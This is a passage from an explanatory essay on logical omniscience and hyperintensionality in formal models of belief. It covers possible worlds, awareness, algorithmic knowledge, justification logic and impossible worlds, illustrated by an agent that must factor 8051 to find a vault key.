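# Logical omniscience and hyperintensionality in formal accounts of what an AI believes and intends

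## Belief as truth in every possible world, and what that implies

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. In its usual model, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in 1962, an agent believes a claim if it is true in every way the world might be that the agent has not ruled out. The model spread from philosophy into computer science, economics and AI, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts, and it is a natural starting point for saying exactly what an AI system believes, what it intends, or whether it has told a lie. But it has a defect that logicians have worked on ever since. An agent in the model believes all logical truths and all logical consequences of its beliefs, a property known as logical omniscience, which no real agent has. The agent also cannot believe one of two claims without the other when both are true in exactly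 the same circumstances.

A simple factoring problem illustrates the difficulty. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 that gave students five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to about 90 in that time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The shortcut is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Suppose an operator tells an agent that a vault's access key is defined as the smaller prime factor of 8051. The key is 83. The agent knows the definition but, like Pomerance during the contest, may not have factored the number.

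### Worlds, and the worlds an agent has not ruled out

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. Every claim is either true or false in it, and no claim is true together with its negation. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, reports that Hintikka came to prefer the term "scenarios" and attributed philosophers' use of "possible worlds" to "intellectual megalomania". For most purposes, a world can be treated as a row in a table. The worlds in the table below differ only in which number the operator chose as the key and whether the vault is locked.

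| World | Key | Vault | "The key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" | "The key is 83" | "The key is below 90" | "8051 = 83 × 97" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 83 | locked | true | true | true | true |
| w2 | 83 | open | true | true | true | true |
| w3 | 89 | locked | false | false | true | true |
| w4 | 89 | open | false | false | true | true |
| w5 | 97 | locked | false | false | false | true |
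| w6 | 97 | open | false | false | false | true |

The key differs from row to row because the operator could have chosen another one, while the last column never changes because the factors of 8051 are the same in every possible world.

When an agent learns something, it rules out some possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman named Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. The hen in the yard always clucks and the dog never barks. The clucking rules out every world without a hen, which leaves one world with a dog and one without. Zoe therefore knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

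Hintikka's clause generalises this. An agent believes A exactly when A is true in every world the agent has not ruled out. In the usual notation, wRw′ means that an agent in world w has not ruled out world w′, and BA is true at w if and only if A is true at every w′ such that wRw′. The same clause serves for knowledge, with the extra condition that the agent never rules out the actual world, since nobody can know a falsehood.

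Before the operator speaks, all six worlds are possible for the agent. Once the agent accepts the definition, only w1 and w2 remain. The vault is locked in one and open in the other, so the agent rightly has no belief about whether it is locked. But "the key is 83" is true in both, so by Hintikka's clause the agent believes that the key is 83, though it may never have done any division. It already believed that 8051 = 83 × 97 before the operator spoke.

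There is no possible world in which the smaller prime factor of 8051 is 89, so we cannot model an agent's uncertainty by adding such a world and saying the agent has not yet ruled it out. Halpern and Pucella illustrate this problem in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* with Alice, who does not know whether a number n is prime. Intuitively, she considers two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is not, but only one of them is possible. Some logicians add the other anyway, as an "impossible world", and so give up the idea that worlds are ways things could be.

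### Four consequences, step by step

[A] is the set of worlds in which A is true, and S is the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out. The agent believes A exactly when S ⊆ [A], meaning that A is true in every world in S. Soysal states the model in this set-based form in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, and each consequence follows from it in a line or two.

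A logical truth A is true in every world, so [A] is the set of all worlds, and S lies inside that set whatever S is. Every agent therefore believes every logical truth, however long. If mathematical truths are necessary, as most philosophers suppose, every agent believes all of those too.

Suppose A entails C, meaning that every A-world is also a C-world, or [A] ⊆ [C]. If the agent believes A, then S ⊆ [A] ⊆ [C], so the agent also believes C. Belief is therefore closed under entailment. The same argument applies when C follows only from several beliefs together, because all of them are true in every world in S. Closure is harmless when it takes an agent from "the key is 83" to "the key is below 90". But it also implies that anyone who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics in 1950 believed Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody proved until the 1990s.

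Closure under equivalence is the weaker principle that whoever believes A also believes anything necessarily equivalent to A, meaning true in exactly the same possible worlds. If [A] and [C] are the same set, S lies inside both or neither. The columns for "the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" and "the key is 83" match in every row, so the model represents them as the same belief. A theory can drop closure under entailment and keep closure under equivalence, but not the reverse, because equivalence is entailment in both directions.

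Finally, the model implies that an agent's beliefs are consistent, provided at least one world is open, a condition that Halpern and Pucella state explicitly. To believe both A and not-A, the agent would need both to be true in every open world, and no world makes both true. If no world is open, S is empty, so S ⊆ [A] holds for every A and the agent believes everything. The model therefore can't represent an agent that has some contradictory beliefs without believing everything, which seems to describe most people.

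Jago lists seven closure principles of this family. Some seem harmless, such as the principle that whoever knows a conjunction knows each half. Others are odder, such as the principle that whoever knows that the key is 83 also knows that the key is 83 or the moon is hollow. Closure under entailment is the strongest, and the rest follow from it. Adjusting the relation R does not avoid the problem. Logicians vary R to decide, for example, whether knowledge must be true or whether an agent that knows something must know that it knows it. But in every model of this kind, whatever R is like, an agent who knows A, and knows that if A then C, also knows C. The assumption also distorts how ignorance is modeled. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) formulates a counterpart on which an agent who is not ignorant of a claim is not ignorant of any of its consequences.

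Degrees of belief do not by themselves remove logical omniscience. Suppose a total weight of 1 is spread over the worlds, and Pr(A), the probability of A, is the total weight of the worlds where A is true. If A entails C, every world that adds to Pr(A) also adds to Pr(C), so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(C). With equal weights on the six rows, "the key is 83" has probability 1/3, "the key is below 90" has 2/3, and "8051 = 83 × 97" has 1. Necessarily equivalent propositions get equal probability, so an agent that is 95 per cent sure that the operator used the smaller prime factor of 8051 must also be 95 per cent sure that the key is 83, even if it has not done the calculation. Allowing for calculations the agent has not done requires relaxing the probability axioms.

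### Extensional, intensional, hyperintensional

Phrases such as "it is not the case that", "necessarily" and "the agent believes that" turn one sentence into another. Logicians call them operators and classify them by which expressions one can swap inside them without changing whether the whole sentence is true.

Negation is extensional, because swapping the sentence it applies to for another with the same truth value never changes the result. In w1 the key is 83 and the vault is locked, so the negations of both claims are false. Necessity is intensional, because swapping a claim for a necessarily equivalent one never changes the result, but swapping it for one that merely has the same truth value can. In w1 "the vault is locked" and "8051 = 83 × 97" are both true, but only the second is necessary. An operator is hyperintensional if swapping even necessarily equivalent claims can change the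 result. Belief seems to be hyperintensional, since an agent can believe that the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051 and not believe that it is 83. Max Cresswell introduced the word in 1975 for cases where swapping logically equivalent claims can change the truth value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), philosophers now use it for necessary equivalents of every sort, including mathematical ones.

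Hintikka's clause makes belief intensional, so any agent with hyperintensional beliefs will depart from the model. It can do so in two quite different ways, and a theory that handles one may not handle the other.

An agent may not have drawn a consequence because it has not done the computation. The agent that has the definition but no factorisation is in this position. It could draw the consequence if it had more time, or if it were given a note reading "83 × 97", which it could check by multiplying.

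An agent may also know that two claims are equivalent and still treat them differently. One job applicant might hear that the chance of getting the job is 40 per cent, and another that the chance of failing is 60 per cent. People can easily tell that these are equivalent, yet psychologists find that they are more inclined to expect success on the first wording. Treating equivalent claims differently is not always a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hyperintensionality, someone watches Mary eat an ice cream. The onlooker sees that Mary is eating it, but does not thereby see that Mary is eating it and that John either has some chips or has none. The two claims are equivalent in elementary logic, but John may be out of view, and further reasoning would not change that.

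Timothy Williamson distrusts much of the evidence for hyperintensionality. People accept "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" but reject "Vera is a female fox because she is a vixen", though "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same. The difference in how the sentences strike people therefore cannot reflect a difference between propositions, and Williamson concludes that philosophers who build theories on such reactions are overfitting to bad data. Critics dispute the psychology behind this. Even if Williamson is right about which sentences sound acceptable, framing effects are harder to dismiss, because the wording changes what people then expect. Failures to draw a consequence are harder still to dismiss, because an agent that needs the factors of 8051 to open a vault cannot open it without working them out, however we describe its state of mind.

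### Three defences of the model

#### The information in a system's state

Many computer scientists never meant the possible-worlds model to describe reasoning. *Relative Knowledge and Belief* (Fischer and Zuck, 1987) says that an agent implicitly knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the system that the agent can't distinguish from the present one, whether or not the agent has inferred it. For example, an agent that has a number n always implicitly knows its prime factors, because n determines them, even though no efficient way to factor large numbers was known. The usual contrast is between implicit belief, meaning what follows from an agent's information, and explicit belief, meaning what the agent actually holds or can use.

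Read this way, the model accurately describes the information a system has, but that leaves out much of what one wants from a notion of belief. In *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, Goldreich and Petrank (1997) imagine that Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number they both already have. Bob gains no information in the information-theoretic sense, but he can now carry out computations that were infeasible before, such as extracting square roots modulo that number. Similarly, two programs that both hold the definition of the key have the same information, and so the same set S, even if only one has run a factoring routine. S therefore cannot explain why one types 83 and the other does not.

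Pomerance remembers a similar blind spot among mathematicians. Most books in the middle of the twentieth century ignored the problem of factoring large numbers because it could be solved in principle, and so seemed trivial. Cryptographers later built systems whose security depends on how hard the problem is to solve in practice.

#### What the agent is committed to

Hintikka's early defence of the closure principles was normative. If someone claims to know certain things, and an argument they would accept shows that q follows from those things, it would be irrational, or in Hintikka's word "indefensible", for them to keep saying they do not know whether q. On this reading, the principles concern what an agent could not reasonably deny, whether or not the agent has thought of it.

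Jago objects to the phrase "an argument that this person would accept". A given agent would never accept some entailments in Hintikka's system, either because the premises are too long for any physical agent to parse or because the agent rejects the logic used in the proof. Conversely, nearly everyone immediately accepts that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time, yet the system does not count this as a logical truth. One can repair the definition by requiring only that a proof exist, but then an agent is committed to whatever is provable from what it knows because it is provable, which gives no independent reason to accept the principles. The problem is worse for inconsistent beliefs, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. It is hard to believe that a person who has mixed up two dates is thereby committed to every claim.

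The possible-worlds account still provides a standard for judging reasoners. If an agent has the definition and someone shows it the multiplication, it ought to accept that the key is 83, and it would deserve criticism if it refused. But this standard doesn't predict what the agent will type into the keypad before it sees the multiplication.

#### Ignorance of what sentences mean

Robert Stalnaker tried to keep the model as a theory of belief proper. On his account, to believe P is to be in a state that would carry the information that P under normal conditions, and to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Such beliefs concern how the world is and have no sentence-like structure, so sets of possible worlds seem to represent them well. But all necessary truths are then the same proposition, the set of all possible worlds,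 and everybody believes it.

Stalnaker explains apparent mathematical ignorance as ignorance about language. Soysal gives the example of Ola, who seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. On this view, Ola is instead unaware that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the one necessary truth. That fact is contingent, since the words could have meant something else, so Ola may not have ruled out the worlds where it fails to hold. An agent stuck on the vault likewise doesn't know which number certain expressions pick out. Different sentences yield different facts of this kind, so the view separates beliefs as finely as one could want.

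The first of two serious objections is that mathematical doubt does not seem to be doubt about meaning. A mathematician who wonders whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes knows what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean as well as anyone does. Soysal thinks this objection can be met by adopting Rudolf Carnap's view that mathematical inquiry consists in finding out whether a sentence follows from the postulates that give its terms their meaning. On that view, a competent speaker may still not know whether the sentence follows.

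Stalnaker himself raised the other, deeper objection. Suppose the agent knows that each axiom of arithmetic expresses a truth, and that every sentence derivable from the axioms by the accepted rules does too. Both are contingent facts about language that an ordinary student knows. The sentence "8051 = 83 × 97" is derivable from the axioms, and its derivability is a necessary truth, so the agent automatically believes that it is derivable. Since belief is closed under entailment, the agent also believes that the sentence expresses a truth. The agent therefore lacks the ignorance about language that was supposed to explain mathematical ignorance.

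Stalnaker replies by dividing the agent into separate belief states, each tied to its own task or context, and treating deduction as combining them. On this view, Ola misses a theorem because the axioms and rules that yield it lie in different states. Soysal answers that Ola can write all the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper, for the single purpose of proving a theorem, and still not see the proof. Soysal's remedy keeps propositions as sets of worlds and keeps the talk of sentences, but adds the condition that the agent must have a procedure that would output "true" for the sentence within some limit on time and effort. Hintikka's clause then no longer defines belief, because truth in all the open worlds is only part of what belief requires.

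### Where the idealisation is harmless

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* treats the problem as one of balancing idealisation against agents' logical abilities, and the right balance depends on the application. Halpern and Pucella note that the standard model has proved useful in distributed computing, security and game theory. It is useful because implicit knowledge sets an upper limit on what an agent can work out. Fischer and Zuck prove that an agent implicitly knows whatever it can reliably compute from its own view of the system. If a processor's messages leave open whether another machine has crashed, no program running on those messages can determine whether it has, so an engineer can stop looking for one. For the same reason, the model suits proofs of secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It is also safe for systems with few enough states for the agent to check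 them all, since the time needed to check a claim against every world the agent considers possible grows only moderately with the number of worlds.

The standard model is a problem when someone needs to show that an agent does *not* know something that its information determines. Suppose the operator publishes 8051, or a number several hundred digits long, and relies on nobody being able to factor it. On the standard model, every attacker who has seen the number knows the key, so every cipher that depends on the difficulty of factoring is broken. Halpern and Pucella give two more examples. In distributed computing, working out the knowledge needed to act at the best moment may take more than polynomial time, and in game theory, players may be unable to compute the equilibrium they are supposed to play.

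## Belief as a list of sentences, an awareness filter or an algorithm

"The key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" and "the key is 83" are true in the same possible worlds, but they are different sentences. One way to let an agent believe one without the other is to make belief depend on sentences as well as worlds. Logicians have done this by listing the sentences an agent believes, by filtering its implicit beliefs, or by specifying the procedure it uses to work out what it knows.

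### Lists of sentences and the deduction model

The simplest repair is to define belief by a list of sentences instead of by possible worlds. In Halpern and Pucella's version, each world w has a set of sentences L(w), and BA is true at w if and only if A is in L(w). If L(w1) contains the definition of the key but not "the key is 83", the agent at w1 believes the first but not the second. The list need not contain any logical truths or any consequences of its other members, and it can contain a sentence and its negation without containing everything else. But an agent could then believe "the key is 83 and the vault is locked" without believing "the vault is locked and the key is 83", a distinction that hardly anyone would want to make.

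*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) adds structure to the list. It represents an agent by a base set of beliefs in some internal language and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their logical consequences. BA is true if and only if the agent's rules derive A from the base set.

Suppose the agent's base set contains the definition of the key and a table of the primes below 100. One of its rules says that if n = p × q, where p and q are prime and p < q, then the smaller prime factor of n is p. Another lets it replace a description of a number with the number itself. It has no rule for division, so it can't derive 83 from the definition. If someone gives it a note reading "8051 = 83 × 97" and it adds this to its base set, the two rules yield "the key is 83".

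The deduction model treats an agent as already believing everything its rules can derive, however many steps that takes. If we add a rule for division, the agent believes from the start that the key is 83, and it would also believe the correct prime factorization of a three-hundred-digit number. The model can therefore describe an agent that lacks a rule, but not one that has the rules but lacks the time to apply them. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis accounted for time by having an agent take one step of reasoning at each tick of a clock. Halpern, Moses and Vardi write in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that an agent in this approach explicitly knows only what it has deduced so far.

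### Awareness as a filter

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed keeping Hintikka's clause and adding a second condition. Each world w has an awareness set, which contains the sentences the agent can entertain there. The agent implicitly believes A at w if and only if A is true in every world it has not ruled out. It explicitly believes A at w if and only if it implicitly believes A there and A is in its awareness set at w. The agent with the definition has ruled out every world except w1 and w2, so it implicitly believes that the key is 83. It does not explicitly believe this if "the key is 83" is missing from its awareness set.

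An awareness filter can remove beliefs but not add them. As long as an agent in this model considers at least one world possible, it cannot explicitly believe that 8051 is prime, because that is false in every possible world. Yet someone who divided carelessly could easily believe it.

Which sentences belong in the set depends on what awareness is. Economists usually take an agent to be aware of a sentence if it has the relevant concepts. As Halpern and Pucella explain, the agent is then unaware of certain basic sentences and of exactly those longer sentences that contain them. This suits a planner who has never thought of some possible outcome of a war, but not the vault. If the operator asks "is the key 83?", the agent understands the question, so the sentence enters its awareness set. Since the agent already believed the sentence implicitly, it now believes it explicitly, and so learns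 the answer just by hearing the question. One could instead count the agent as aware of a sentence only once it has worked out whether it is true. The model then gives the right result, but only because the modeller has added the outcome of the calculation to the awareness set by hand.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, find a related fault in Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge, even when the agent's problem really is a lack of awareness. Two students are asked in an exam, "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both have learned every fact the proof needs, including the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Student a has all of these facts in mind. Student b isn't thinking of the exterior-angle theorem, so b never reaches the intermediate step that two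 of the angles add up to 60 degrees, and can't answer. But b's implicit knowledge includes everything that follows from what b has learned, and the question makes b aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees", so b explicitly knows the answer on Fagin and Halpern's definition. More generally, under this definition, anyone who implicitly knows both A and "if A then C" explicitly knows C as soon as they are aware of C, even if they are unaware of A.

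Kubono and Tojo's repair enlarges the set of worlds that matter for explicit knowledge. Two worlds look the same to an agent if they agree on every sentence the agent is aware of. Let w be the actual world, v a world that differs only in that the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees, and u a world where angle x is not 30 degrees. Student b is not aware of the angle sum, so w and v look the same to b. Neither student could tell v from u, because without the angle sum the last step of the proof is missing. To know a sentence explicitly, an agent must be aware of it, and the sentence must be true in every world that can be reached from the actual one through a chain of worlds in which the agent cannot tell each from the next. For b the chain runs from w through v to u, so b does not explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees. Student a is aware of the angle sum and can tell w from v, so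 a explicitly knows it.

On this definition, explicit knowledge still requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together no longer suffice. Some closure remains, since an agent that explicitly knows A and is aware of a logical consequence of A also explicitly knows that consequence. Kubono and Tojo also set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. An agent that knows how to divide but has not yet found the factors of 8051 is in much the same position. The repair also relies on a world, v, that is impossible given the diagram and Euclid's geometry. Kubono and Tojo can include v because their logic treats facts of geometry as ordinary sentences that could have been false. Applying the repair to the vault would similarly require a world in which 8051 is not 83 × 97.

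### What a procedure outputs

Halpern, Moses and Vardi build the computation into the model by dividing an agent's state into its local data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a sentence A and the data as input and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of A if and only if the output is "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know A, not that A is false, and "?" means that the agent can't compute whether it knows A.

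The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because requiring only that a correct algorithm exist would be too weak. If one trivial program always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No", one of them must be right about whether the agent knows A. An agent able to run both would still know nothing unless it knew which to use.

An algorithm is sound if it outputs "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the sentence, and "No" only when it does not. Even a program that always outputs "?" is sound. An algorithm is complete if it never outputs "?". If an agent's algorithm is both sound and complete, its algorithmic knowledge coincides with its implicit knowledge, and the agent is again logically omniscient. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the algorithm is not sound, a "Yes" amounts to belief, which may be false.

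Suppose the agent at the vault divides 8051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, keeping track of those it has ruled out. Since 83 is the 23rd prime, 23 divisions are enough to find the key. After 20 divisions the agent has only reached 71. The table shows its output under two time limits, and the output of a careless version that concludes 8051 has no factors if it runs out of time.

| Procedure | "The key is 83" | "The key is greater than 71" | "8051 is prime" |
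|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 23 divisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stops after 20 divisions | ? | Yes | ? |
| Stops after 20 divisions and treats 8051 as prime | No | Yes | Yes |

All three agents have the same data and the same open worlds, w1 and w2. The first two procedures give sound answers to these questions, but the careless one gives its agent the necessarily false belief that an awareness filter could not represent. The method matters as much as the time limit. An agent that used the shortcut from Pomerance's contest problem would find 83 × 97 on its first attempt and would then only need to check that both numbers are prime. Halpern and colleagues make the same point with blackjack, where an expert and a novice may have the same information about the cards but use very different algorithms to interpret it.

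In their model, an algorithm must finish within one round, a basic unit of the system's activity, so longer computations must be spread over several rounds. An agent that can do ten divisions per round comes to know the key in the third round, without observing anything new.

One can also limit how fast the running time grows. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* treats explicit knowledge as "feasible" when the agent's procedure for deriving facts runs in polynomial time. An early example is a logic that Hector Levesque published in 1984. A database built on it outputs "Yes" when a query follows from the stored sentences in a stricter sense than the classical one, and "?" otherwise. For sentences in a certain standard form, it runs in polynomial time and is never wrong, but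 it misses some consequences.

Algorithmic knowledge is the same as Fagin and Halpern's explicit knowledge if the agent's algorithm is sound and the agent counts as aware of exactly those sentences for which the algorithm outputs "Yes" or "No". The algorithm then determines the awareness set, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it.

### Omniscience as a matter of cost

An adult can work out how never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found such a strategy for chess, though both follow from the rules. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, object that lists, awareness sets and algorithms do not explain the difference, because each either lets a piece of knowledge through or blocks it. Blocking hard conclusions tends to block easy inferences too. If we restore the easy inferences, the hard conclusions come back, since a long proof is a chain of easy steps.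 They want to model an agent more like a correctly written factoring program, which has all the relevant information and subroutines and lacks only resources.

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets (2009) judge a theory of knowledge by the computational resources needed to justify its claims about what is known. A theory avoids omniscience if, for every valid statement of the form "F is known", F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that statement. A stronger version of the test requires an algorithm that finds the proof in polynomial time.

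Standard epistemic logic almost certainly fails both tests. In this logic, the statement that F is known is only one symbol longer than F, so passing the weaker test would mean that every valid F had a fairly short proof. Checking validity is hard enough that this would imply NP = coNP, and passing the stronger test would imply P = NP. Most complexity theorists think both equations are false.

Justification logic passes the test. Instead of "F is known", it uses statements of the form t:F, meaning that t justifies F. If s justifies "if A then C" and t justifies A, then the combined term s·t justifies C. At the vault, t could stand for the operator's message defining the key, and s for the calculation showing that if the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051, it is 83. The term s·t then justifies "the key is 83". A long calculation needs a long term, so the statement of what is known grows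 with the calculation behind it. Artemov and Kuznets point out that stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone prove it, whereas the proof term that the program Coq produced for the Four Colour Theorem contains enough information for another computer to reconstruct and check the proof.

The test assesses theories rather than individual agents, so it can't determine whether the agent at the vault has found the key. Polynomial bounds describe how the computation required grows with input size, so no single four-digit number can violate them.

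### Where the list comes from

The main objection to all these models is that they are too flexible. For any finite set of sentences, one can construct a list, an awareness set, an algorithm or a model with impossible worlds that makes an agent believe exactly those sentences. Without further restrictions, no law of belief holds in all of the models. Whether the agent types 83 or 89, we can put "the key is 83" or "the key is 89" on its list to match, so the model predicts nothing. Halpern and Pucella accept that a sentence list by itself is "really only a representation of knowledge", and that anyone using one of these models must explain where its list, awareness set or algorithm comes from.

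The natural reply is to base the list or algorithm on how the agent actually works. If we know that an agent tries primes in order and stops after 20 divisions, we can predict that it will factor 8023, which is 71 × 113, and fail on 8051. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) formalize this idea in a logic that takes the agent's computational mechanism as a parameter. If the mechanism meets certain conditions, we can reason soundly about another agent's beliefs by simulating it.

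Cryptographers already do something similar. In a standard model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983, an eavesdropper can split a joined message into its parts and decrypt any message for which it has the key, but it cannot break a cipher. Halpern and Pucella turn these rules into a knowledge algorithm that determines which messages the eavesdropper can extract from those it has intercepted. Unlike an arbitrary list, this model can be tested against behaviour, because a real attacker who broke the cipher would prove it wrong.

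Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* applies the same principle to awareness. In this logic, an agent explicitly believes the sentences in its belief base and is aware of any sentence built from the basic sentences that occur in that base. An agent whose base contains only the definition of the key, as a single basic sentence, is not aware of "the key is 83". If it adds "if the key is 83, the vault has two locks", it becomes aware of "the key is 83" without explicitly believing it. The modeller still has to specify the base, but the base then determines the awareness set.

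Engineers often have a specific procedure in mind when they talk about what a machine knows. Halpern and colleagues discuss the instruction that machine A should stop sending a message once it knows that machine B has received it. In practice, A waits for an acknowledgement from B. Before that arrives, A may receive a message from a third machine that could only have been sent after B got A's message. A then implicitly knows that B has it, but A's program does not normally check for this. A therefore keeps sending, and we can predict when it will stop only if we know which test it runs.

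This reply is not available when nobody knows the procedure. Halpern and Pucella imagine that Alice wants to know whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but doesn't know which algorithm Eve is using. They suggest an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message in some worlds but not in others, and Alice assigns a probability to each group of worlds. This represents Alice's uncertainty well enough, but she can't use it to work out which messages Eve will be able to read next.

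## Adding impossible worlds

An agent that has not factored 8051 might say that, for all it knows, the key could be 83 or could be 89. Hintikka's original model cannot represent the second possibility, because no possible world makes it true. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka (1989) responded to the charge of logical omniscience by letting agents fail to rule out worlds that look possible but are not. Veikko Rantala developed formal models with such worlds in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives several definitions of an impossible world, including a way things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail. A world where the smaller prime factor of 8051 is 89 meets the first definition.

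### A world where the key is 89

Sentences are true or false at a possible world in the usual way. The modeller assigns each impossible world i a set of sentences C(i), and a sentence A is true at i if and only if A is in C(i). BA is still true at w if and only if A is true at every world that the agent has not ruled out, but those worlds can now be impossible as well as possible. Logic itself does not change, because a valid sentence is still one that is true at every possible world.

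Suppose the agent at the vault has accepted the operator's definition and leaves open w1, w2 and one impossible world, i.

| World | "The key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" | "The key is 83" | "The key is 89" | "The key is below 90" | "8051 = 83 × 97" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2 | true | true | false | true | true |
| i | true | not true | true | true | not true |

The agent believes the definition and believes that the key is below 90, since both are true at all three worlds. It does not believe that the key is 83 or that 8051 = 83 × 97. If it multiplies 83 by 97, it can rule out i and comes to believe that the key is 83. Working out a consequence therefore rules out worlds, as an observation does.

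The model can also represent the careless agent that believes 8051 is prime, which an awareness filter could not do. We make "8051 is prime" true at some impossible worlds and leave only those worlds open to the agent. But the modeller freely chooses which sentences C(i) contains. If we delete "the key is below 90" from C(i) for an open world i, the agent no longer believes that the key is below 90.

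### What each approach can represent

Halpern and Pucella collect results comparing impossible worlds with sentence lists, awareness sets and algorithms. Each approach can represent an agent that believes exactly the sentences in any finite set F, even a contradictory one. This is immediate for a list or an algorithm. For impossible worlds, we leave open a single world i with C(i) = F. For the awareness model, we rule out every world and make F the awareness set. Every sentence is then true in all the open worlds, because there are none, so the agent implicitly believes everything but explicitly believes only the sentences in F.

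This is why no principle of belief holds in all of these models. For example, a model where F contains a single conjunction and nothing else refutes the principle that whoever believes a conjunction believes each half. The only statements about belief that hold in every model are instances of ordinary propositional logic, such as "the agent believes A or it does not".

The approaches stop being equivalent if the agent must leave at least one possible world open. Lists and algorithms are unaffected, because they do not depend on which worlds are open. In the other two approaches, everything the agent believes must now be true together at some possible world, so neither can represent the careless agent. These two also differ over beliefs about beliefs. In an impossible-worlds model, an agent that believes that it believes A must now believe A, because "the agent believes A" is true at the open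 possible world only if A is true at every open world. In an awareness model, the awareness set can vary from world to world, so an agent can believe that it believes the key is 83 without believing that the key is 83.

Adding probabilities makes the difference larger. The weights on the open worlds must sum to 1, so at least one world must be open. An awareness model puts weight only on possible worlds, so necessarily equivalent sentences still get equal probability. Suppose instead that w1 and w2 each have weight 1/4 and i has weight 1/2. The definition then has probability 1, but "the key is 83" has probability 1/2. If C(i) contains neither "the vault is locked" nor its negation, each has probability 1/4, so their probabilities sum to 1/2. If C(i) contains both, the sum is 3/2. Each sentence's probability must lie between 0 and 1, but the usual rules relating the probabilities of different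 sentences need not hold. In *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, Elliott (2019) identifies a further difficulty: under weak assumptions, most of the propositions one can construct from possible and impossible worlds are inexpressible.

### Choosing a model, and choosing the worlds

Halpern and Pucella advise choosing a model according to why the agent falls short of omniscience. If it lacks a concept, an awareness set built from basic sentences works well. If it lacks computing power and we know its procedure, we should model the procedure. If we do not know the procedure and care only whether it succeeded, a list or an awareness set is enough. Impossible worlds are most natural for describing the situation as the agent sees it. For example, Alice could not tell whether n was prime. If n is in fact prime, an awareness model can represent her with a single world where n is prime and add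 that she is not aware of the fact. This correctly describes what she knows, but leaves out the possibility she has in mind that n is not prime.

The modeller must still decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella propose including every world that fits a description of the situation, then discarding those that a simple test shows to be impossible. A quick test might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. A test with more resources can discard more worlds.

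At the vault, the agent knows that the key is the smaller of two prime factors of 8051. The key is at most 89, because 90² is more than 8051. We include one world for each of the 24 primes up to 89, and 23 of these worlds are impossible. If the test divides 8051 by the first 20 primes, it discards every world where the key is 71 or less and leaves those where it is 73, 79, 83 or 89. The agent then believes that the key is greater than 71 but not that it is 83. This matches the algorithmic model's result for 20 divisions, but we had to know how the agent divides to get it.

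The same method can produce contradictory worlds from ordinary rules. Suppose one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members to play. If someone lists the combinations of student, faculty and female, and adds what the rules imply for each, they will include a world where a woman who is both a student and on the faculty is both permitted and not permitted to play. Nobody intended that world, but a person who had not compared the rules might well fail to rule it out.

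### Why one easy step leads to all the others

If any set of sentences can serve as an impossible world, an agent can believe that it is snowing heavily, and that it should wear a winter jacket if it is snowing heavily, without believing that it should wear one. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, object that we rely on people's ability to make such inferences when we explain their actions. Someone who holds both beliefs and does not want to get ill will normally put on the jacket. Bjerring and Skipper therefore want a model of agents who are not omniscient but are logically competent, meaning that they do not miss the trivial consequences of their beliefs. A consequence is trivial if the agent can reach it in at most n applications of its inference rules, for some small n.

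Requiring every open world to contain all the trivial consequences of its sentences is the obvious way to secure competence, but it also brings back the remote consequences. A long proof is a chain of easy steps, as Artemov and Kuznets observed of other models, so a world that contains the premises must contain the first line of the proof, then the second, and so on to the conclusion. If an agent can perform each of the 23 divisions in one step, every world that contains the definition of the key also contains "the key is 83".

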